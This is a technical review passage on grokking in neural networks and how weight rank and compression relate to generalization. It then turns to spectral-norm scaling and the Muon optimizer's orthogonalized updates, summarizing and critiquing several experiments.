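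Xu's most consistent early sign of grokking requires training data to compute. It is the difference between the weights after two gradient steps on different batches and the weights after the same steps in reverse order. On Dyck and SCAN, this difference rose 400 to 2,300 steps before accuracy reached 95%. But it also rose 30- to 50-fold on modular operations where the network never generalized, so a rise does not guarantee grokking.

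### When generalization disappears again

Prakash and Martin trained networks for far longer than is usual in grokking experiments and found that the networks could later stop generalizing, which they call anti-grokking. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units each, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 per digit. They multiplied the standard starting weights by eight and trained with AdamW for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked near 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The final test accuracy was well above the 10% expected by chance for ten digits, although the paper's abstract describes a fall to chance.

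Prakash and Martin detect the collapse from the weights by shuffling all the entries of a matrix and counting the singular values that still lie far above the edge of the random bulk. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the entries, so an ordinary learned direction disappears. An outlier can survive if a few entries are extremely large, because a matrix's largest singular value is always at least as large as its largest entry.

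The first-layer matrix, for example, is 200 by 784, and its entries started with a standard deviation of about 0.165, which puts the random edge near 7. After the collapse, one entry was about −14.8. If most of the other entries had kept their initial spread, this entry alone would produce an outlier, wherever shuffling placed it.

The shuffled matrices had no outliers before grokking or at peak accuracy. After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 outliers on average and the second had one. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the number of outliers rose from zero to between three and seven per matrix as test accuracy fell from about 97% to 68%.

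Large entries could also explain why the share of the transformer embedding's energy in the three main frequencies fell from 89% to 12%. Each entry belongs to one number, and a spike at one number contains every frequency equally, so a few very large entries would spread the energy more evenly across frequencies.

The outliers can be detected without any data, but they don't measure how much generalization a network has lost. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, the MLP had two outliers in the first layer and one in the second by the end of training, yet its test accuracy declined only slightly from its peak. A histogram of the weights would also reveal extreme entries, without a singular value decomposition.

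The power-law exponent α is less consistent. At the collapse, its average fell from 2.9 to 1.1 in the MLP but rose from 2.0 to 3.9 in the transformer. The transformer's average had been 4.1 before grokking, so α alone could not distinguish a network that had not yet generalized from one that had stopped generalizing.

Anyone with test data would see the collapse in the test accuracy. Test loss would probably show it too, because the component of the transformer's outputs at the main frequency was about seven times larger than at peak accuracy, and larger outputs tend to make wrong answers more confident. Whether the training loss also changed is an open question, since loss can change even while training accuracy stays perfect. If it did change, the outliers would be less useful as a warning, because people already monitor training loss.

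### Complexity and compressibility

Researchers have also described grokking as a fall in complexity. DeMoss and colleagues reported in 2024 that a complexity measure based on how far a network's weights can be compressed rises during memorization and falls as the network generalizes. This kind of compression is closely related to reducing rank. A 113-by-128 matrix takes 14,464 numbers to store, but a rank-6 version takes only 1,446, enough for six input directions and six output directions with their gains multiplied in. If compressed size and effective rank fall together, they may reflect the same change, so one does not independently confirm the other.

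Prakash and Martin tested three measures that Golechha had proposed for following grokking: the share of inactive hidden units, an entropy computed from the absolute values of the weights, and the change in a network's predictions when 10% of its weights are set to zero. In the MLP, these measures changed as the network learned to generalize but did not clearly mark the later collapse in generalization. The share of inactive units, for example, mostly kept rising through both.

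### Why the timing leaves the cause open

When validation loss and effective rank fall together, low rank may be helping the network generalize, the solution that generalizes may happen to need few directions, or weight decay may be promoting both changes separately.

The Dyck and SCAN experiments can't separate these explanations, because the networks that grokked had weight decay and the comparison networks did not. A large gap could simply result from the decay. The network that Yunis and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs shows that low rank and generalization can occur together without decay, but not which leads to the other. Xu found a similar case among 12 modular arithmetic runs without decay. The gap between squared singular values of recent updates declined in only one run, which also generalized, around step 41,700.

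During training, Xu also suppressed the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions in which the weights had been moving. This delayed or prevented grokking on Dyck, SCAN and modular arithmetic. The result shows that this part of the gradient affects grokking, but it doesn't show whether the singular value gap does, because Xu did not control the gap. Testing whether low rank itself helps would require changing the rank directly, for instance by capping it.

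## Grokking: experiments that impose or prevent low rank

If low rank helps a network generalize, imposing it early should make grokking happen earlier, and preventing it should delay or stop grokking. Yunis suggests that the network first memorizes its training pairs, and that weight decay then makes it generalize by pushing it towards low rank. Mehendale and Chopra tested this idea with rank caps and a rank penalty. They also measured when compression happens in networks that grok and in networks that only memorize.

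### Two networks and their controls

| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 128 hidden units that square their input | One layer, four attention heads, no normalization |
| Loss | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Training pairs | 35% | 30% |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Random starts that grokked | 15 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Networks that memorize without grokking | 5 | 7 |

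Both networks learn addition modulo 97. Mean squared error compares the outputs with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

The seven transformers that never grokked include the only one of the 30 that failed. The other six had weaker weight decay, three at 0.1 and three at 0.3. The five MLPs in the last row were trained on random labels. They are a weaker control because they did not fully memorize their training data and ended with a training accuracy of 84%.

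Mehendale and Chopra defined their timing measure on the first 15 transformers before training the other 15, so they could not have fitted the measure to the second group. They also trained 15 MLPs on multiplication modulo 97 and 15 on addition modulo 113.

### Compression follows generalization, not memorization

Every transformer fitted its training pairs by step 250, but the onset of generalization ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Compression would therefore come at about the same step in each transformer if memorization triggered it, but would vary with the onset if generalization did.

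Weight decay causes part of the fall in effective rank, independently of either event. By step 4,000, it has shrunk the initial random weights to 2% of their size. This alone lowers the effective rank of the input matrix of the transformer's MLP block to about 60% of its starting value, where it levels off. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured only the second drop.

On average, the second drop was steepest 905 steps after the onset. The standard deviation of this lag between networks was 506 steps, which is small given that the onsets were up to 14,500 steps apart. In the 15 held-out transformers, the average lag was 850 steps. Compression therefore follows the onset closely and is unrelated to the time of memorization.

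But the drop began on average 1,888 steps before the onset. Test accuracy was about 34% when the drop began, and it had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. Compression therefore can't explain the first improvement in test accuracy, but it could have contributed to the rest of the rise to 95%.

Weight decay may explain why effective rank keeps falling after the onset, because directions that the gradient has stopped maintaining fade only gradually.

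The order is clearer in the MLP. The effective rank of its first layer rose slightly until after the onset and first dropped below 99% of its maximum about 6,400 steps after the onset. Compression came after the onset in all 45 MLPs across the three tasks.

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, also disputes the finding of Yunis and colleagues that effective rank and validation loss drop together. In Truong's MLPs, the embedding's effective rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network generalized. In the MLPs that generalized fully, the effective rank at the grokking step was three to five times its final value.

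The lag depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalization, which rescales the activations, 87% of the embedding's compression was complete by the grokking step. When Truong added layer normalization and changed nothing else, this fell to 25%. The figure for Mehendale and Chopra's embedding is 78%, close to the 87%, if one includes the early decay of the random weights. Some of the disagreement about timing may therefore come from whether researchers count that decay as compression.

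### How far the transformer compresses

From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of the MLP input matrix fell by about 60% in the transformers that grokked, but by 15 to 23% in the seven that did not. Longer training or stronger weight decay can't account for the difference, because it remains when the networks are compared at fixed training steps with weight decay held at 1.0. The table gives the average number of directions that hold 99% of this matrix's energy, with the number of networks in brackets.

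| Step | Before their own onset | After their own onset | Never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17) | 43 (12) | 84 (1) |
| 12,500 | 72 (9) | 32 (20) | 86 (1) |
| 15,000 | 67 (8) | 22 (21) | 81 (1) |

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the networks acquire low rank at the transition. But the networks that had not yet grokked had somewhat fewer directions than the one that never grokked. Because only one network never grokked, the comparison can't show whether this difference is meaningful.

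The output count, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10%, also fell. The embedding, the unembedding and the two MLP matrices each needed 27 to 53 directions 3,000 steps before the onset, 11 to 17 at the onset and 8 to 13 by the end of training. In the seven transformers that never grokked, the final counts ranged from 23 to 83.

Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing *subspace crystallization*. The subspace's final size fits the known solution. About 90% of the embedding's energy is in about four frequencies, which take up about eight directions.

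For three of the four matrices, the output count had completed half of its fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset. At about the same time, the networks stopped relying on memorized answers. To detect this, Mehendale and Chopra removed the solution's main frequencies from the outputs and measured the training loss on the remainder. This loss rises when the remainder no longer contains the memorized answers, and it had completed half of its rise about 1,000 steps before the onset. This matches the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, in which the network discards its memorized solution.

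### Why a rank cap needs a full-rank control

To cap the rank of a weight matrix W at r, one can write it as AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, and train A and B instead. This changes training even if r is large enough to allow any W. If G is the gradient with respect to W, a small step of gradient descent changes W by −ηG. With two factors, the change is approximately

−η (G BᵀB + A Aᵀ G)

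so the steps are larger along directions in which A and B are already large. Weight decay also acts differently. It shrinks both factors, so without a gradient their product fades about twice as fast, and it penalizes the nuclear norm of the product.

The MLP shows how misleading a comparison without a control can be.

| First layer of the MLP | Average grokking onset |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,483 |
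| Two factors, full rank (r = 128) | 1,667 |
| Two factors, r = 64 | 2,450 |
| Two factors, r = 32 | 4,133 |
| Two factors, r = 16 | None within 100,000 steps |

Capping the rank at 32 makes grokking about 2.5 times slower than in the full-rank control, whose matrix is also split into factors. Grokking with the cap is still three times faster than with the ordinary matrix, but that speedup comes from the factorization, which makes grokking more than seven times faster when the rank isn't limited.

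In the transformer, factorization instead delayed grokking. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that the nuclear-norm penalty causes the delay, since it is negligible at the MLP's weight decay of 0.01 but strong at the transformer's 1.0.

### Rank caps in the transformer

The transformer is the better test because its solution needs only about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so a rank cap well above these numbers does not rule the solution out. Each row below summarizes five random starts, and the average onset includes only the networks that grokked.

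| Matrix and cap | Grokked | Average onset | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factorization | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100% |
| MLP input, full rank | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| MLP input, 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| MLP input, 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| MLP input, 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| MLP input, 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| Embedding, full rank | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
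| Embedding, 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| Embedding, 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| Embedding, 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| Embedding, 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

None of the rank caps on the MLP input matrix clearly made grokking happen earlier. The early onset at a cap of 8 comes from one network; the other four failed to grok. The earlier averages for the capped embeddings are also misleading, because they leave out the networks that had not grokked by step 25,000.

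The evidence is stronger for the embedding. All five control networks grokked, compared with 5 of the 20 with caps. If caps made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The effect of each cap is uncertain, though, since fewer networks grokked with a cap of 32 than with the tighter cap of 24.

For the MLP input matrix, the onsets vary too much for the experiment to rule out a moderate benefit. The reported averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the cap of 32 that runs from about 7,000 steps earlier to nearly 8,000 steps later.

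The factorized matrices ended with an effective rank of 8 to 12 whatever the cap, and so did their full-rank controls. Comparing them therefore tests whether limiting the rank from the start helps, not whether networks that end with low rank do better than networks that don't.

### A penalty on the singular values

Mehendale and Chopra also imposed low rank on the MLP without factorizing it, by adding a small multiple of the first layer's nuclear norm to the loss. At step 11,500, before any of the networks had grokked, the effective rank was about 116 without the penalty and 79 with a penalty of strength 10⁻⁷. This penalty also delayed the average onset of grokking from step 12,700 to 16,200. Penalties of 3 × 10⁻⁸ or less barely changed the onset, and those of 3 × 10⁻⁷ or more prevented learning.

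This avoids the side effects of factorization, but it tests the idea on a network whose solution needs nearly all its directions. A penalty on those directions might delay grokking in the MLP even if low rank would help a network whose solution needs fewer directions.

### A network that generalizes at high rank

At the onset of grokking, the MLP's first layer had an effective rank of about 116 out of 128 and an output count of about 122, which contradicts the idea that generalization requires low rank.

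Its loss partly explains this. A target of 1 for one answer and 0 for the other 96 contains every frequency equally. Leaving out one frequency removes a cosine and a sine, 2 of the 97 equal components, and changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%. That exceeds the 10% tolerance of the output count. The first layer also receives the two numbers as separate inputs, so each frequency takes up four directions.

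Cross-entropy only requires the correct answer to have the largest output. MLPs trained with it still had output counts of about 120 just after the onset, and these fell to between 70 and 81 by the end of training. When Mehendale and Chopra raised the weight decay to match the transformer's rate per step, the final count was higher, at 118. They attribute the remaining difference to the architecture, because attention passes the transformer's MLP block an input already confined to a few directions.

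The first layer of the original MLP does compress late in training, to an effective rank of about 104, but this depends on ε, a small constant in the AdamW optimizer. AdamW adds ε to the number by which it divides each average gradient, to prevent division by zero. Late in training, the gradients are so small that ε dominates this number. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, AdamW then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸ = 100,000.

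To test this explanation, Mehendale and Chopra continued training three MLPs from step 20,000 with different optimizers, keeping the decay per step the same. The average effective rank was 115.1 at the start.

| Optimizer | Effective learning rate | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 114.8 |
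| Gradient descent | 10,000 | 114.6 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent | 100,000 | 108.3 |
| SGD with momentum | 100,000 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | Up to 1,000,000 | 94.7 |

Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every run, so changing ε can prevent or double the late compression without affecting generalization on this task.

Weight decay also reduced the fall in effective rank, the opposite of its effect in most networks. The MLP's effective rank fell by 14.9% after grokking without weight decay, but by only 0.5% with a coefficient of 0.1. The late fall occurs because the largest singular values keep growing, and weight decay restrains that growth. The average onset of grokking changed only from step 12,700 to step 13,400.

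### Is compression a signature or a cause?

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause. They present strong evidence against the idea that low rank triggers grokking. The transformer's test accuracy rises before its second drop in rank begins, and the MLP generalizes without compressing first. Imposing low rank in advance did not clearly help either network.

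The evidence is weaker on whether compression helps complete the transition. As a transformer groks, it discards directions that carry memorized answers. Those directions may distort its outputs on new pairs, so removing them could raise test accuracy from 34% to 95% even if something else started the grokking.

Capping the rank from initialization doesn't test this possibility, because it removes directions before it is clear which ones are useful. The network may need many random directions at first to find a few good ones. The compression during grokking is selective and comes after the solution has begun to form.

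Two other experiments would test it more directly. The first is to train a transformer normally until it has memorized its training pairs, then remove its weakest singular directions and see whether grokking comes sooner. The second is to keep the weak directions from shrinking during the transition and see whether test accuracy still reaches 95%. Both would need controls that change the weights by the same amount without changing their rank.

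### Penalties that seem to cause grokking

Some experiments seem to show that pressure towards low rank causes grokking. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) penalized the entropy of the singular values in transformers learning four modular operations. Effective rank fell as these networks generalized, but stayed nearly full in networks trained without any regularization, which never generalized.

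DeMoss and colleagues state that their method causes grokking, but their result doesn't show that the entropy penalty was responsible. The method also adds random noise to the weights and uses a weight decay coefficient of 1. That much weight decay was enough for 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's 30 transformers to grok without the entropy penalty or the noise.

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer that normalizes its queries and keys, so rescaling the query and key matrices doesn't affect its outputs. Once the gradient has vanished, ordinary weight decay only rescales these matrices. Li's alternative subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so the smallest reach zero first.

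With 40% of the pairs used for training, this low-rank decay reduced the stable rank of the query and key matrices from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps. Test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary weight decay, the stable rank stayed near 25 and test accuracy remained below 50% over the same period.

Here compression preceded generalization, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Li tested decay coefficients only up to 0.05. Mehendale and Chopra used 1.0, and even with that their transformers needed at least 6,500 steps. The two methods also acted on different sets of matrices, since only ordinary decay applied to the embedding. Li reports no results across several random starts and says the experiments don't establish a causal link.

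Low rank in the query matrix is also poor evidence of generalization on this kind of task. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the query matrix fell to rank 4 even in the runs that never grokked. The network outputs its answer at the final position, which always holds the equals sign, so each of the four heads needs only one query direction.

### Mixing activations to prevent compression

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to prevent compression in a transformer's activations rather than its weights. They measured spectral entropy, which is how evenly the variance of the last hidden activations is spread across directions. In every network, this entropy dropped before test accuracy reached 99%, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

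They then replaced 10% of each example's activations with those of another example during training. On average, this delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420, or to step 22,664 when they also kept the overall size of the weights on its usual course. They interpret the delay as evidence that the fall in entropy drives generalization.

But mixing doesn't directly prevent that fall in entropy. If the examples are paired at random, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect the entropy only by altering training. It also gives the final layer partly wrong information about every example, which could delay grokking for other reasons. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects.

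They also report that mixing kept the entropy above the level at which networks normally grok. All ten networks with mixing still grokked, so crossing that level can't be necessary for grokking. It isn't sufficient either, because the entropy of an MLP fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

### Tasks where low rank is the answer

Mehendale and Chopra tested only modular arithmetic. Even on algorithmic tasks, rank may not fall in every matrix. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) reports that the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the next layer's rank fell in two stages, the second around the time of grokking.

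In matrix completion, by contrast, pressure towards low rank produces delayed generalization. In an experiment from *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a product of two matrices first fits the visible entries but predicts the missing ones badly. Weak weight decay then shrinks all but three of the product's singular values, and the product approaches the true low-rank matrix. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that a nuclear-norm penalty also causes grokking in a shallow version of this problem, but a penalty on the squared weights does not.

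Low rank constrains the answer much less in modular addition than in matrix completion, where it determines the missing entries once enough others are known. A rank-8 embedding can place the 97 numbers anywhere in an eight-dimensional space, and few of those arrangements form the circles that the known solution uses.

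## Spectral-norm scaling and orthogonalized updates

The optimizer also affects a weight matrix's singular values, because it determines how far the weights move along each singular direction at each step. Muon, which several developers of large language models now use, moves the weights about equally far along every singular direction of its update. The reasoning behind Muon starts from wide networks, where an update's spectral norm (its largest singular value) predicts the update's effect better than the size of its entries does.

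### Feature learning at any width

The width of a layer is the number of activations it outputs. A learning rate that suits a narrow network may make a much wider one unstable or leave its hidden layers almost unchanged. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) therefore require a typical hidden activation to have a size of about 1 at every width, and a training step to change it by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as width grows. They call this feature learning. The definition concerns only the size of the change, so a network that memorizes random labels can also satisfy it.

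A vector of n activations of size 1 has length √n. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs must therefore turn a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out, and its update must change the output by a similar length. Both need a gain of about √(n_out/n_in), which gives the spectral condition:

‖W‖ ∼ √(n_out/n_in) and ‖ΔW‖ ∼ √(n_out/n_in)

Here ΔW is the update, the double bars denote the spectral norm, and ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides stays within fixed bounds as the width grows.

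The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input, so the condition keeps activations and their changes from becoming too large. They are also large enough if the weights and updates stretch real inputs by close to that factor. Random weights with standard deviation s stretch a typical input by about s√n_out. Their spectral norm is about s(√n_in + √n_out), which is at most twice as large if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. A gradient update from one training example has rank 1, and its only input direction is that of the example's own activations, so it stretches them by the full factor.

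In a deep network, the input h to a layer changes as well, so the output changes by

ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

The condition limits each term to a length of order √n_out. Yang and colleagues also assume that the terms don't cancel, that nonlinear functions preserve the scale of the activations, and that the batch size doesn't grow with width. Larger batches give updates of higher rank, but in an image classifier with 300 units per hidden layer, the stable rank of the update stayed below 10 even for large batches.

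### One layer at two widths

For a layer with equally many inputs and outputs, all of size about 1, the table compares the random starting weights, a rank-1 update aligned with the input, and a random matrix with the same Frobenius norm as the update. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Matrix | Width | Typical entry | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Contribution to each output |
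|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Starting weights | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank-1 update | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-1 update | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random matrix | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random matrix | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At width 10,000, each output is a sum of 10,000 terms. For the aligned update, the terms have size 0.0001 and the same sign, so they add up to 1. For the random matrix, the terms are the same size but have random signs, so they mostly cancel, leaving about 0.01.

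The wider layer's update has 1% of the Frobenius norm of the weights, but it changes the outputs by as much as the weights contribute. So whether the weights of a very wide network "barely move" during training depends on how one measures the movement.

Width also affects whether a learned direction is visible in the spectrum. The threshold for standing out from the random bulk, half the bulk's edge, is 1 at both widths in the table. Updates that satisfy the spectral condition can cross this threshold at any width, but updates whose spectral norm shrinks with width may leave the learned directions hidden in the bulk.

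Under plain gradient descent, the condition can be met by making each layer's learning rate proportional to n_out/n_in and choosing suitable starting weights. Yang and colleagues show that this reproduces the maximal update parametrization, an existing scheme that lets developers tune a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. They compared it with an older scheme, the neural tangent parametrization, on 200 photographs of airplanes and cars. Networks with widths from 16 to 4,096 reached nearly zero training loss under both schemes. As the width n increased, the relative change in the hidden activations stayed roughly constant under the maximal update parametrization but fell as 1/√n under the neural tangent parametrization, a 16-fold drop over that range. The relative change in the weights' spectral norm followed the same pattern.

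### The steepest step under a spectral-norm limit

If the spectral norm measures how strongly an update can affect activations, a natural choice is the update that lowers the loss most for a given spectral norm. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, derive it. Let the gradient G have singular values σᵢ and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. For a small update, the loss changes by approximately

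Σ σᵢ uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ

If the spectral norm of ΔW is at most η, no factor uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ can be lower than −η. The loss can therefore fall by at most η(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and the update

ΔW = −η UVᵀ

achieves this. It keeps the singular directions of the gradient and sets every singular value to η. This is the orthogonalized update.

Suppose the gradient has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, and the limit is 1:

| Update | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Approximate fall in loss |
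|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, scaled to the limit | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| Orthogonalized update | 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 11.1 |

The orthogonalized update moves the weights 100 times as far along the weakest direction, but lowers the loss by only 10% more. The advantage grows when there are many weak directions. With one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the orthogonalized update would lower the loss by 110 and the other update by 20.

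The result also depends on limiting the spectral norm. If we limited the Frobenius norm to 1.73 instead, the best update would be proportional to the gradient and would lower the loss by 17.4. Bernstein and Newhouse justify the spectral norm with a linear model trained on squared error, whose inputs have length √n_in. In that case,

loss(W + ΔW) ≤ loss(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (n_in / 2n_out) ‖ΔW‖²

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the approximate change in loss given above. Minimizing the right-hand side gives an orthogonalized update. The argument for deep networks takes more work, and it also leaves out momentum, which practical optimizers use.

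Adam fits the same framework. Without its running averages, it moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, which is the steepest step when the limit is on the update's largest entry. This controls the spectral norm only loosely, because an n-by-n matrix with entries of 1 and −1 can have a spectral norm anywhere from √n to n.

### How Muon computes an update

Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. For each weight matrix, it performs these steps:

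1. Add the new gradient to a running sum, M ← μM + G. With the default μ = 0.95 in PyTorch, a widely used software library, a gradient's contribution halves about every 14 steps. Optax, another library, uses Nesterov momentum by default, which gives the newest gradient extra weight.
2. Divide M by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Call the result X.
3. Apply the Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times: X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X. Call the final result O.
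4. Multiply O by a factor for the layer's shape. To satisfy the spectral condition, this factor should be proportional to √(n_out/n_in).
5. Apply weight decay and the update, W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηO.

The third step works because XXᵀX has the same singular vectors as X, and its singular values are the cubes of those of X. Each iteration therefore replaces every singular value x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The method avoids a full singular value decomposition and needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform quickly.

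Bernstein and Newhouse describe a simpler polynomial, 1.5x − 0.5x³. Applying it repeatedly makes any starting value between 0 and √3 converge to 1, but very small values grow by a factor of only 1.5 per iteration, or 7.6 over five. PyTorch and Optax use a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315 by default. With these coefficients, five iterations multiply very small values by about 485. According to the code of NequIP, which includes a copy of Jordan's implementation, they were chosen to maximize the slope at zero.

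In exchange, the singular values never settle at 1. For a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, the default coefficients give:

| Stage | Starts at 10 | Starts at 1 | Starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After division by the Frobenius norm | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 0.00995 |
| Iteration 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Iteration 2 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Iteration 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
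| Iteration 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The three values initially spanned a factor of 100 but end within 2% of one another, at about 0.7. Other starting values can end anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.20. In *What's Muon?*, the blogger leloykun considers this spread too large and proposes different coefficients for each iteration. Amsel, Persson and colleagues designed another polynomial method, Polar Express, for the same purpose, and note that speed matters more than precision for this step in deep learning.

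PyTorch's documentation recommends Muon only for the weight matrices of hidden layers, and a standard optimizer such as AdamW for biases and embeddings. Biases are vectors, so they have no spectrum to flatten. Embeddings are matrices, but each token selects a single column instead of mixing all of them, so Bernstein and Newhouse argue for limiting the length of the longest column rather than the spectral norm. In a language model trained with Muon, the embedding's spectrum may therefore reflect AdamW's updates rather than Muon's.

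### Weight decay limits the spectral norm

If O has a spectral norm of at most 1, one step of Muon can raise the spectral norm of the weights by at most η, however large the gradient is. Weight decay meanwhile lowers it by a fraction ηλ. When ηλ is below 1,

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖W_new‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ)

A spectral norm that starts below 1/λ therefore stays below it, and any excess above 1/λ shrinks at least exponentially. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves this for exact orthogonalization. With PyTorch's defaults of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and any excess at least halves every 6,900 steps or so. Because the default polynomial can produce singular values of up to 1.20, the limit in practice is closer to 12. The shape factor also multiplies the limit, so a factor of √(n_out/n_in)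 makes the limit scale with width as the spectral condition requires.

The limit may have little effect over a typical training run. Even if every update pushed the top singular direction the same way, its singular value would take about 21,000 steps to grow from 2 to 9 at the default settings. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the limit would be 100.

Chen and colleagues also show that, with a smooth loss, limited gradient noise and suitably decreasing learning rates, Muon approaches a stationary point of the loss subject to the limit on the spectral norm. At such a point, either the gradient is zero or the weights have a singular value of exactly 1/λ along every singular direction in which the gradient is nonzero. The limit does not penalise singular values below 1/λ. Under gradient descent, however, weight decay on two matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, which can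 reduce small singular values to zero. The same decay coefficient can therefore favour low rank under gradient descent but not under Muon.

### Directions too weak to orthogonalize

The Newton–Schulz iteration leaves a singular value of zero at zero, so it can't raise every small value to about 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) illustrates this with the polynomial 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which leaves values of 0.003 or less at no more than 0.1 after five iterations. The threshold depends on the polynomial. The default in PyTorch and Optax raises 0.003 to 1.11, and only values below about 0.0002 stay under 0.1.

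Magakyan and colleagues trained language models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters to see how small the values get in practice. They divided each momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm and tracked its singular values. One singular value dominated each spectrum, often by a factor of ten or more, and most of the others were close to zero. The median settled early in training, at a lower level in larger models. In layers up to about three-quarters of the way through the network, this level fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.25. In the last layer, it fell much faster for some matrices, with exponents as steep as −0.96.

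Greater width could account for most of the milder decline, where an exponent of −0.25 implies a 2.5-fold fall in the median. If a spectrum keeps its shape but spreads over n directions, dividing by the Frobenius norm makes a typical singular value proportional to 1/√n. The largest model was five times as wide as the smallest, so width alone would lower the median 2.2-fold. An exponent of −0.96 implies a fall of about 31-fold, more than width alone would cause, so the momentum spectra of the last layer must also have become more uneven.

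Magakyan and colleagues extrapolated two of these trends to a model with 300 billion parameters. The last three columns below show how different polynomials would change the median singular value, calculated from the polynomials' published coefficients. The second set of coefficients comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a community effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the third from the language model DeepSeek-V4.

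| Matrix | Parameters | Median | Default, 5 iterations | NanoGPT, 5 iterations | DeepSeek-V4, 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, three-quarters through | 2.8 billion | 0.005 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Query, three-quarters through | 300 billion | 0.0014 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Attention output, last layer | 2.8 billion | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Attention output, last layer | 300 billion | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

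With five iterations, half the directions in the last layer's attention output matrix would get less than half of a full update, even at 2.8 billion parameters. At 300 billion parameters, those directions would get almost no update, though this is an extrapolation to a model about 100 times larger than the largest that Magakyan and colleagues trained.

Leaving out the weakest directions of each update may not hurt performance much. Magakyan and colleagues trained models with up to 354 million parameters using only the strongest directions. Keeping 90% of them worked as well as full Muon, and keeping 50% was only slightly worse. Training was 10 to 20% less data-efficient with 25% of the directions, and about 50% less data-efficient with 10%.

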